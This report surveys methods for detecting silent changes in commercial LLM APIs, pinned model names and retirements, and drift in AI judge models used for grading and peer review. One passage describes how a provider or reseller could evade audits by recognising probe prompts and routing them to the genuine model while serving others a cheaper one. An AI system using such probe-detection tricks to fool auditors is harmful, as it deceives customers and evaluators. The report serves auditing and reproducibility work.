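In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues tried 1,000 prompts on each of 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one border input on 73% of them. Trying more prompts and paying for extra reasoning tokens raised this to 78%. They also found that many endpoints behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than at temperatures just above it. They suspect that providers treat zero as a special case, but they can't explain the size of the jump.

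The team also checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change if the answers stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then differed clearly from it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition, a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year. This is higher than the rate in the log probability study, but the two are not comparable because the studies used different endpoints and definitions of a change.

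A public record directly confirms one of the eight. On January 29, 2026, Together AI began sending requests for `Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3` to `Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512`, a newer model with about twice as many parameters, as its name indicates. Under the policy in Together AI's *Deprecations*, the company redirects requests after three days' notice if the new model is an upgrade of the same lineage and behaves very similarly. It does not redirect them to models with materially different capabilities or behaviour, because a silent redirect "would be misleading". Together classified this change as "Same lineage, upgraded version", but Chauvin calls the new model "entirely different". Users could still rent a dedicated endpoint for the old model.

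Swapping the whole model is easy to detect, so this case shows little about how well B3IT detects subtle changes. Two more of the eight changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. A third host, Together, had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23, and Chauvin and colleagues think the other two may have done something similar.

### Cause, effect and evasion

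None of these tests can identify the cause of a change, or even distinguish new weights from a change in the serving stack. Chauvin and colleagues do not consider this a serious drawback. In their view, the provider should disclose any systematic difference because it can affect a study's reproducibility. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model has become less capable needs other evidence.

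A detected change may also have little or no effect on a particular benchmark. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their scores on a set of programming problems. The distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the score differences (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of endpoints were far apart but had similarly low scores, because they got the problems wrong in different ways. One of the 37 changes in the log probability study was probably trivial. The tokens' text changed but their probabilities didn't, which suggests a superficial change to the software that converts tokens into text.

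These tests can also miss real changes. A provider could encourage the model to end its answers sooner, and a test that checks only the first token might miss it. Intermittent faults are also hard to catch. Even in its worst hour, Anthropic's 2025 routing error would have affected only two or three of the 15 answers B3IT collects in a day. These cheap methods therefore work better as alarms than as replacements for a benchmark. When one goes off, the evaluator can rerun the full benchmark, or rescore some saved answers if the endpoint is a judge model.

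Many endpoints don't provide what the most sensitive tests need. When Chauvin and colleagues tried the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, only 164 (23%) of the 710 that responded returned log probabilities. GPT-6 Astra has no log probability or temperature settings, so evaluators can't use log probability tracking or lower the temperature for border inputs. Some reasoning models also hide their reasoning, so the first token users see comes after a long stretch of hidden text. This stopped B3IT from working on two endpoints at Amazon Bedrock.

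On recent models, short text answers have been enough to settle a coarser question, whether a reseller is serving the model it advertises. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours, 50 times for each of five prompts. Different models tend to choose different options, so a statistical test on the counts can reveal a substitution. They tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, substituting each model for each of the others. For the four models they examined most closely, more than 99.5% of the verdicts were correct, and an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. But changing the configuration sometimes made an unchanged model fail the test.

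A provider that wanted to hide a change could try to recognise the probes, since few ordinary customers send the letter "x" every hour and ask for a single token. It could then answer them with the old model or with log probabilities stored from it. Miao and colleagues warn that a dishonest reseller could likewise send suspected probes to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Chauvin and colleagues think that such tricks would risk inconsistencies elsewhere, and that their discovery would hurt a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

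Providers can also block a test without meaning to. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, though not through its own service. This made one-token probes impossible through OpenRouter, but there is no evidence that OpenAI was trying to prevent monitoring.

A passed test is weaker evidence than a failed one. *Real Money, Fake Models* notes that passing Model Equality Testing does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the answers in the sample. Evaluators who want firmer assurance need the provider to cooperate, for example by supplying cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer.

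## Does a dated model name fix what is being tested?

Evaluators who would rather prevent changes than detect them can pin a model version. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, the best way to get consistent output is to both use pinned versions and run evaluations, because behaviour can change between snapshots. How much a pinned name fixes depends on what the company promises to keep the same, for whom and for how long.

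### What the companies promise

Anthropic makes the most explicit promise, but it does not cover the whole serving stack. Anthropic tells customers that if a previously stable name starts to behave differently, the most likely cause is an update to the serving infrastructure. OpenAI's advice implies that a snapshot is steadier than an alias. Google's "usually don't change" is the weakest promise of the three.

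The notice periods come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's guide to its models.

| Company | When an alias moves | Minimum notice before retirement | Requests for a retired model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Changelog records updates to `chat-latest` | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Fail |
| Anthropic | Aliases exist only for older models and follow the newest dated snapshot | 60 days | Fail |
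| Google | With each new release; 2 weeks' notice by email if the change could break programs | 2 weeks for previews | Fail or go to another model |

OpenAI makes an exception to its periods for safety and legal problems, which may require a faster shutdown. Its list of retirements is also inconsistent about the snapshot `gpt-4-1106-preview`, which appears both among the models OpenAI shut down on March 26, 2026 and among those it planned to shut down on October 23.

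The last column of the table matters most for measurement because an evaluator may not notice that a different model is answering, as with DeepSeek's redirected names.

Google has redirected model names that looked fixed. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash`, and requests for `gemini-3.5-flash` to `gemini-3.6-flash`. It had released 3.7 Flash for general use only eight weeks earlier, with an introductory price that was supposed to last until the end of the year.

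The new model may not belong to the same product line. In September 2026 Google told customers that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. On November 2 it deprecated two of them, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. From December 1, Google sent requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` to `gemini-3.8-flash`, so a benchmark run under the old name in November and again in December would have compared a Pro model with a Flash model. Google also plans to redirect `gemini-4-argon` on December 15, two weeks after announcing the change and about two months after the model's general release.

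A provider can redirect a dated name to a different model. On June 26, 2025, Google redirected `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` and `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06` to `gemini-2.5-pro`, which it had released nine days before. It did not plan to shut down the two dated names until December. An evaluator who had pinned the March preview and repeated a test in July would have been testing the June model. Google does not promise to keep previews for long, but the date would have made the name look like it identified a fixed version.

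Companies that resell access to models have their own schedules for retiring them. DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, emails customers 14 days before it retires a model, removes the model from its control panel a week later, and then returns an error to any program that still requests it. It may adjust these periods for models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to match the developer's schedule. Anthropic notes that Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of its service set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so a snapshot can be gone from one service and still available on another.

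Google handles old model names in more than one way. Google Cloud, the company's business platform, offers aliases that always point to the latest stable Gemini model, but warns customers about errors when a model reaches its retirement date. If two customers pinned the same Gemini model on different Google services, one could therefore get an error when the model retired, while the other got answers from a new model.

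### Bound and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis's idea of referential stability makes it possible to say what goes wrong in these cases. Their definition has three parts: an identifier *i*, such as a model name; a resolution *r*, which is whatever turns the name into a particular system; and a context *C*, which is a set of times, places and users. Write r(i; c) for the configuration that someone reaches by using the name on one occasion *c*. The name is stable over the context if

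r(i; c) is the same configuration for every *c* in *C*.

A model name can be stable in one context and unstable in a wider one. Someone comparing two models in an afternoon needs each name to refer to the same model only for that afternoon and on one account. A regulator certifying a model needs its name to refer to the same model for every user the certificate covers, until the certificate expires.

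Suppose a safety team tests a hosted model in March and finds that it refuses 96 of 100 requests for dangerous advice. In June, a school considers using the model because of this result. The school can rely on the result only if the system tested in March really refused 96 requests and the school's own requests will reach the same system. Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim bound if the model name it uses refers to the same configuration throughout the context in which people will use the claim. If the company replaced the safety filter in April without changing the name, the claim is unbound. It may still be true of the March system, but the school cannot use the name to reach that system.

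A bound claim can also be false. If the team chose requests that were too easy to refuse, the school would reach the right system but still be misled about it.

By the definition of stability, a retired model's name is stable if it always returns an error, because everyone gets the same result. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore also require the name in a bound claim to lead to an actual configuration. By this standard, a claim about a retired snapshot is unbound for anyone who wants to check it now, however stable the snapshot was before it was retired.

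Model names can be compared to the names in Git, a system programmers use to track versions of their code. A Git branch is a name that moves to the newest version, much like a model alias. A tag is supposed to mark one version permanently, but somebody can move or delete it. A commit hash is calculated from the contents, so different contents get a different hash. A dated model name resembles a tag. It keeps referring to the same model because the company chooses not to change it, and customers have no hash to check it against.

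This can be a problem for regulators as well as researchers. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's chatbot Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded that xAI correct the problem. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed as a fix. Without knowing that, an investigator can test today's Grok but can't be sure that the results apply to the version that produced the images.

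### A label for every configuration

OpenAI has offered customers something closer to a hash, a field called `system_fingerprint` that appears in some of its responses. According to OpenAI's *Chat*, customers can use it to learn about system changes that might affect whether repeated requests give the same output. If the field worked as a stable reference, an evaluator could record its value in March and look for the same value in September.

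Ristea and Mavroudis tested this between March 11 and May 10, 2026, using six OpenAI model names (two aliases and four dated snapshots). For each measurement, they sent one name the same prompt 100 times, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed (a number meant to make random choices repeatable). All requests came from one account and one internet address in the United States. They measured each name about twice a day and collected 11,600 fingerprints per name, or 69,600 in total.

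Every model name had many different fingerprints, from 37 for the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` to 223 for the alias `gpt-4.1`. The most common fingerprint for each name accounted for only 7.2% to 18.8% of its responses.

These shares put a limit on how useful the field can be. If the values have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that two randomly chosen responses have the same value is

p₁² + p₂² + …,

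which can't be more than the largest share. Even for the steadiest snapshot, then, at least 81% of pairs would have different fingerprints. For `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, whose commonest value had a share of 8.4%, it would be at least 91%. OpenAI has advised developers to treat a changed fingerprint as a sign that the system has changed, but a developer who compared two responses in this way would have raised the alarm almost every time.

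The fingerprint seems to depend on the model version as well as on something that varies much more often. The alias `gpt-4o` had 137 fingerprint values and the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` had 129, with 121 in common. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which said the alias pointed to that snapshot. The other two GPT-4o snapshots shared no values with any other name.

`gpt-4.1` matched its snapshot less closely. They shared 156 values, but the alias had another 67 that never appeared for the snapshot. OpenAI may have served the alias from a wider range of machines, or some rare values may have appeared in only one sample by chance.

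Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that even dated names do not lead to a consistent serving configuration. Their evidence clearly shows that the fingerprint cannot confirm that two people tested the same system. It is weaker evidence that the systems differed in any way that matters to an evaluator. They define a name as unstable only if it leads to *materially* different configurations, and OpenAI has not published exactly what causes the fingerprint to change. A new value might mean a new safety filter or a different group of otherwise identical machines. Their analysis counts the fingerprint values but does not compare the answers that came with them.

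Evaluators are losing even this imperfect signal. OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API does not include it.

### Changing labels, steady outputs

The fingerprint results seem to conflict with the log probability study described earlier, in which Chauvin and colleagues found no changes on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints during more than four months of hourly checks in 2025. The results cover different periods, so OpenAI could have started to vary its configurations more in between. Both results could also have been true at the same time.

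Suppose OpenAI serves a snapshot from two groups of machines with different fingerprints and sends each request to one of them at random. Because of rounding, one group gives a certain token a log probability of −0.40 and the other gives it −0.44. The fingerprint would change between consecutive requests about half the time. Chauvin and colleagues, however, compared averages of 24 responses. Each average would be close to −0.42, and the difference between two of them would have a standard error of only about 0.006. Their field study required a shift of 1.0 to report a change, so it would not have reported one here.

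That high threshold also limits what the study shows about pinned names. Its finding of no change on OpenAI's endpoints rules out only large, lasting shifts in the probabilities of the first token. The study could have missed smaller shifts, as well as changes to filters or long answers that a one-letter prompt would never trigger.

One study's fingerprint can change when nothing important has, and the other's strict threshold can miss a change that matters. Together, the results are consistent with the weights behind OpenAI's pinned names mostly staying the same while the serving stack varies constantly, usually with little effect. Neither study observed the weights, so this is an inference from two indirect signals. Anthropic describes roughly the same pattern for its own models.

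Evaluators could check directly whether fingerprint changes matter by saving the answers along with the fingerprints, grouping the answers by fingerprint and applying a two-sample test like the one Gao and colleagues used to compare hosts. If answers with different fingerprints differed no more than answers with the same one, the changes would be harmless, at least for the prompts tested. If some fingerprints came with noticeably different answers, evaluators would know which ones to worry about.

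### Before the release

Customers can't pin a model until the company gives them a name for it, but some of the most widely reported scores come from tests before release. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 with results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the preview on 100 puzzles that it keeps hidden. The model solved 75.7% within the benchmark's spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing.

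OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize tested it again, and it scored 41% with low reasoning effort and 53% with medium. The medium score is nearly 23 points below the lower of the December scores. That gap is more than three standard errors for two tests of 100 puzzles each, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The released model used less computing at every setting than the December preview. OpenAI had also trained the preview, but not the released model, on some of the benchmark's public puzzles, and had adjusted the released model for use in chat and other products. Each of these differences could have lowered the score, and the two sets of results can't show how much each contributed. They also don't show that the released model was worse in general, since OpenAI had prepared it for other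 work.

Because both models were called "o3", news reports and buyers connected them. A customer who pinned `o3-2025-04-16` would have kept the April version, but pinning could not have given them the model that scored 87.5%. ARC Prize now lists the December results under "o3-preview", which at least keeps readers from treating the two models as one.

Safety audits can have the same problem with higher stakes. Ristea and Mavroudis describe an auditor who gets early access to a model and certifies it before its public release. The auditor's claim is supposed to apply to the released system, but companies often keep adjusting a model until launch, and the auditor may be unable to verify that the released version is the one they tested.

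### After the retirement

OpenAI plans to shut down `o3-2025-04-16` on December 11, 2026, about 20 months after the date in its name. After that, outsiders who want to check the April scores will have to rely on records of the original runs, unless OpenAI arranges continued access. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

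Other snapshots were available for less time. Anthropic retired `claude-opus-4-1-20250805` on August 5, 2026, exactly a year after the date in its name, and `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` after 14 months. Academic research is slow by comparison. If a team tested Opus 4.1 when it was new, spent six months on the analysis and waited another six for a journal to publish the paper, readers would be unable to replicate the result through Anthropic's own API.

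Retirement also affects research on reproducibility. OpenAI was due to shut down `gpt-4-0613` on October 23, 2026. Angermeir and colleagues had used that snapshot to try to reproduce a study of code translation. The steadiest model name in the fingerprint test, `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, was on the same shutdown list. Readers can still see which versions were tested, but nobody can repeat the tests exactly once those versions are unavailable.

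An evaluator may be able to keep testing a snapshot that its developer has retired if a partner's platform still offers it. The weights may be the same, but the evaluator has to show that the other platform's filters, settings and software do not affect the score. The easiest way is to run the test on both platforms while both still offer the model.

A provider can also remove a setting used in a test before it retires the model. Starting with the API version dated October 21, 2026, Anthropic returns an error for any request that sets the temperature or either of two related controls. An evaluator who moves to this version can't repeat a test of an older Claude model at temperature zero, even if the snapshot is still available. Earlier API versions still accept the temperature setting for models before the 4.7 generation, so a complete record of a test must include the API version as well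 as the model name.

A snapshot gives an evaluator time to compare it with its replacement, as NAEP and the Bureau of Labor Statistics did by running their old and new instruments together. The time is often short. Google released `gemini-3.8-flash` on September 2, 2026 and began redirecting `gemini-3.7-flash` to it on October 8, so customers had 36 days to run both. Anthropic's minimum notice is 60 days, and OpenAI's is six months for its main models. The Bureau of Labor Statistics got its first estimate wrong even with an 18-month overlap.

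Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models takes them away from researchers who need them for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again, but has not set a date.

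## What happens to scores when an AI judge changes?

When a provider changes a model used for grading, every later score comes from a different instrument, even if the graded systems stay the same. Perspective API is an early and well-documented case. Since 2017, Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered this free service for rating the toxicity of comments, and it became a standard research tool. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

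### Perspective API

A user sends Perspective API a text and gets back a score from 0 to 1. The score estimates how likely readers are to find the text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make them leave a discussion. Researchers usually call a text toxic if it scores above 0.5. Jigsaw retrained the model behind the service from time to time and did not let users call an earlier version. It announced some updates in an online group but warned that scores could change without notice.

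Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its creators had used Perspective API in 2020 to pick 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the sentences in February 2023, only 5,228 were still in the top quarter. The dataset also splits each sentence into a prompt and a continuation, and the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 had gone the other way.

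The new version may well have been better, but even an improvement disrupts comparisons over time. Many of the prompts it no longer rated toxic contained words such as "black", "white" and "sex", and some of the largest drops in score were for text with foreign names or technical terms such as "Bitcoin". The largest increases were mostly for text with slurs.

HELM, a benchmark that adds new language models as they appear, had this problem within about six months of its launch. Its maintainers scored each model's text for toxicity once, when they added the model, and kept the result. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved text of all 37 models. The share of toxic text changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking, where the least toxic model comes first. OpenAI's `text-curie-001` rose from 35th to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. An Anthropic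 model dropped five places although its share barely changed.

The updates also gave newer methods for making models less toxic an unfair advantage. Researchers proposing a method often copied their rivals' scores from older papers and scored only their own model's text, and later versions of Perspective API tended to give lower scores. One method, UDDIA, had a published score of 33.2% for the most toxic of 25 attempts at each prompt. A few months later, the same text scored 23.6%. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the rival methods too, UDDIA compared less well with them than it had in its own paper.

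They could discover this only because other researchers had saved and shared the text their models generated. They recommended that maintainers of benchmarks like HELM keep a control set, known in testing as an anchor set, and rescore it whenever they add a model.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will shut down after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. Anyone who builds a replacement can score the same texts and work out how the two scales compare, much as in an overlap period. But this will not recover the older, unnamed versions that produced many published results.

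### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways in which a new version of a judge model can differ from the old one. They write the score that version *v* gives to an object *x* as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b).

Here z(x) is a list of assessments of the object, such as how sound and how novel a research proposal is. The weights w set how much each assessment counts, b is a constant, and g is an increasing function that turns the total into a score. The new version of the judge may have a different w, b or g.

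If only b changes, every total moves by the same amount and the objects keep their order. Zhang and Yang call this a change of origin. Calibration corrects it by converting one version's scale to the other's, as in equating.

If a new judge weighs the criteria differently, some items can change rank. In an invented example, two judges score three proposals. The old judge gives soundness and novelty equal weight, and the new one gives soundness three times as much weight as novelty.

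| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 5.75 |

The average has fallen by 0.25. Adding 0.25 to every new score restores the average but still leaves C below A, though the old judge scored C higher. The old judge gave both A and B a 6, so no formula based only on the old score can turn one into a 7 and the other into a 5. A change of order can be fixed only by rescoring the old proposals with the new judge or by continuing to use the old judge.

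A loss of resolution occurs when g becomes so flat that different proposals get the same score. If a new judge gives all three proposals a 7, subtracting 0.83 restores the old average but does not show which proposal is best. Zhang and Yang advise against using such a judge at all.

The researchers tested three pairs of models, all open-weight so that they could be sure which weights they were running. The models scored a fixed set of 348 proposals based on submissions to machine learning conferences, for which human reviewers' scores and criticisms were available. Of these, 48 served as anchors, including 12 that were clean and 12 that had known flaws. The researchers fixed their prompts and analysis plans before each of six stages.

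| Version change | Shift in average score | Separation of clean and flawed anchors | Turnover in top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% |

The second column shows the shifts for proposals outside the anchor set, in standard deviations of the scores. Gemma's shift is consistent with zero. The third column shows the gap between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, also in standard deviations. A larger gap means the judge tells them apart better.

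Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. At most 7% can have scored higher, so the tie-breaking rule determined at least three-quarters of its "top 30%". Choosing 30% of the proposals at random would have replaced about 70% of the old selection, not far from the 59% actually replaced.

Turnover also includes noise, because a judge can score the same proposal differently on two runs. When the unchanged Mistral 3.1 was run again, 38% of the proposals in its top 30% were replaced. In a separate analysis with repeated runs, changing the version added about 14 percentage points of turnover beyond the noise for Mistral, 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma. By this measure, the Gemma update changed the top group the most, although the average score barely changed.

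Gemma's average score changed little between versions because large changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest, so no single correction for severity can be right for both groups. Gemma 4 is probably the better judge, since its scores agreed with the reviewers' soundness ratings better than those of any other model in the study. But a team that switched to it could no longer track a trend by comparing new scores with old ones.

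Qwen's rankings moved somewhat more than noise would explain, so even its change was not purely a uniform shift in scores. A straight-line conversion fitted to the whole set of proposals reduced the spread of individual score changes by less than 8% for both Qwen and Gemma. Much of Qwen's spread was noise. Gemma's individual changes mostly recurred when the researchers scored the proposals again, so the conversion was missing a real effect.

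The choice of anchors also mattered. Gemma 3 had scored every anchor between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to show how the two scales were related. A conversion fitted to 24 of these anchors made the average gap on other proposals about 13 times larger. But fitting Qwen's conversion to 40 or more randomly chosen proposals typically removed at least three-quarters of its average gap.

Mistral 3.2 still responded to the proposals' content. It wrote different comments on each one, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the clean ones, which Mistral 3.1 had not. Rewording the scoring instructions restored part of the lost spread in the scores, and the scores did not collapse when the same model reviewed computer code. So whether a model is fit to judge depends on the task and the prompt as well as the weights.

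Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls before anyone adopts a new judge. It tests for a loss of resolution, then a change of order, then a change of origin. Because they set the thresholds after seeing some of their results, their later tests on two pairs of hosted models are more informative than the earlier ones. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the check correctly showed that the new judge could still distinguish good proposals from bad and that its scores needed calibration. But it underestimated the change. The two versions gave different accept-or-reject decisions on 12.5% of the anchors and on 33% of a larger set of proposals. Calibration reduced the 33% to 19%.

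### Frontier models as peer reviewers

The same kinds of change appear in the most capable current models. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, before the conference made its decisions. The models rated papers from 1 to 4, and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as a vote to accept.

The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Opus 5.5, released in September, on 183 randomly chosen submissions. It fell by 53 points between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 60 submissions. On a smaller sample, Opus 4.6 accepted 82% of papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%, while 31% of the human reviews were favourable. A conference that tracked the quality of its submissions with the latest Opus model would have recorded a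 sharp drop over those seven months even if the papers had not got worse.

Much of the change was an overall shift in scores rather than a reordering of the papers. On 57 papers, the two Opus versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.73, even though their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. Telling the models the acceptance rate did not correct the shift. When the prompt stated that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asked for ratings to match, Opus 5.5 still accepted 12% and Opus 4.6 now accepted 92%.

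The models also used little of the scale. They gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while humans did so in 60 of 72. On one sample, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each rated 23 of 24 papers a 2. On 40 papers with known decisions, the two models' ratings were no better than chance at distinguishing accepted papers from rejected ones. When Guo asked for each paper's percentile among all submissions instead, the chance of ranking an accepted paper above a rejected one rose to 66% for Sol and 72% for Astra. Asking for a finer score can therefore recover some of the distinctions lost in coarse ratings, if the evaluation includes that question from the start.

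Guo then looked for the source of the drift by removing the scores from the reviews and having each Opus version rate both versions' critiques. On average, critiques by Opus 5.5 led to an acceptance rate 35 points lower than critiques of the same papers by Opus 4.6. The gap was also 35 points when GPT-6.1 Sol did the rating. It was still 24 points after the critiques were rewritten to keep their technical content but remove evaluative wording. The rewritten Opus 5.5 critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for Opus 4.6. The newer model found more faults and also converted them into scores differently. Zhang and Yang's formula doesn't account for the difference in faults found, because it assumes that both versions make the same assessments z(x) and differ only in how they combine them.

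Some updates make little difference to a judge's accuracy. Yang and colleagues had successive releases of the Chinese model MiniMax judge which of two answers was better. Neighbouring releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points in accuracy on any of three datasets, and none of the nine differences they tested was statistically significant. But judges with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts, and two that are each right on 85% of pairs could disagree on up to 30% of them.

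### Twelve models grade the same essays

*LLM Judges as Raters*, a study by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli published in August 2026, checked AI judges with the methods that testers use on human graders. Twelve models from four companies graded 2,377 essays at least three times each, except for one model that became unavailable. Of these essays, 977 were practice essays for a Brazilian national exam marked out of 1,000, and the other 1,400 were in English.

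On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient model gave 30 points more than the human graders on average and the strictest gave 189 fewer, a spread of 219 points. All twelve models' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding or subtracting a constant does not change a correlation. A school that chose a grader by its correlation would not notice even a very large difference in severity. On the English essays, the gap between the strictest and most lenient models was 15–33% of the score range, while two trained humans differed by 1% or less.

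All five changes of version moved the average by more than chance would explain.

| Version change | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next, so a company's past updates are a poor basis for predicting whether a future one will make a judge more lenient or stricter. The models all ran on one platform, Amazon Bedrock, and the study cannot separate the effects of changes in the weights from those of changes in the serving stack.

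Sunkavalli then tested whether human-scored essays could help correct the grades. The simplest correction shifts every grade by the model's average difference from the human graders. With 100 human-scored essays, this reduced the typical error (the root mean square difference from the human scores) from 191 points to 160. With only ten essays, the error fell to 167. A straight-line conversion did slightly better, at 154, and an equipercentile conversion did worse, at 178.

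Most of the error remained because the models and humans disagreed about individual essays, not just about the average. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed under the human score but failed under Nova Lite, one of the strictest models. After calibration this fell to 10%, but the share that failed under the human score and passed under Nova Lite rose from 1% to 16%. If the human scores are right, the calibrated model still made the wrong decision on 26% of essays.

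Calibration works much better for averages. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two equally good year groups, the second group would appear to have done 133 points worse. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays would remove this false decline on average, and in 95% of cases the remaining error would be no more than 13 points. The calibration essays have to be the same kind as those being graded, because the models' severity differed considerably between the two essay collections.

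A monitor that only has to detect a change can be small. In the study, it scored the same 20 essays with both versions of a judge and used a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference per essay is larger than chance would explain. The per-essay differences had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, so the average over 20 essays had a standard error of about 11 to 23 points. The monitor had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. It could not reliably detect the 19-point Opus shift with 20 essays; that required about 100.

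The study also used 12 other essays to check whether a model's behaviour had changed under the same name. Partway through the study, the provider restricted Sonnet 4 as a "legacy" model, and all 12 essays were refused at the next check. By then, Sonnet 4 had finished grading the Brazilian essays, but it never graded the English ones.

Several predictions that Sunkavalli registered before collecting the data were wrong. One was that a new version would change a model's severity without affecting its agreement with human graders, measured by a statistic that accounts for how far apart two scores are. In four of the five cases, agreement changed too. Monitoring agreement can therefore help detect such changes, but it does not show whether the model has become stricter or more lenient. Sunkavalli also predicted that correcting for severity would change which models agreed best with the human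 graders, but no change in the ranking was larger than chance could produce.

A prediction about accuracy failed too. Even with several gradings averaged, the best model was more accurate than a second trained human on only one of the four English essay sets. The study also tested for the halo effect, in which a grader's general impression influences each separate mark. The main test narrowly suggested that models were more prone to this than humans. A later check on essays to which both had given separate marks did not support that result, and Sunkavalli considers the question open.

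### Did the system get worse, or did the judge get stricter?

The researchers in these experiments knew when the judge had changed, but a team that calls its judge through an alias may not. There is little long-term evidence on how often a judge changes under the same name. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of judge models, warns that hosted models can drift silently, but all its tests took place within five weeks.

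Suppose a company uses a judge model to grade its chatbot's answers as they come in, and the scores start to fall. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) adds a fixed set of old, human-scored answers to this stream, and the judge grades one of these anchors after every few new answers. The anchors' text never changes, so a worse chatbot cannot affect their scores. If the judge's scores for the anchors move away from the human scores, then the judge's weights, its serving stack or the company's grading prompt has changed.

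Li measures the evidence with an e-process, which works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. All scores are between 0 and 1. For each anchor, the monitor calculates

d = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2,

and compares it with the average value of d from before monitoring began. The evidence starts at 1. To test for a stricter judge, the monitor multiplies it each time by

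1 + bet size × (old average − d).

A second e-process reverses the sign to test for a more lenient judge. If the judge has not changed, d will be above its old average about as much as below it, and the evidence will not tend to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 40 is then at most 1 in 40, however often the team checks. If a judge gives two kinds of score, such as accuracy and clarity, the team needs four e-processes to test each score in both directions. With a threshold of 40 for each, the chance of any false alarm is at most 4 in 40, or 10%.

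Suppose the judge becomes stricter and d is always exactly 0.05 below its old average. The formula for d halves the difference, so the judge's scores have fallen by 0.10. With a bet size of 1, each anchor multiplies the evidence by 1.05. The evidence first raises the alarm after 76 anchors, when it reaches about 40.8. If the judge grades one anchor for every five new answers, this takes about 380 new answers.

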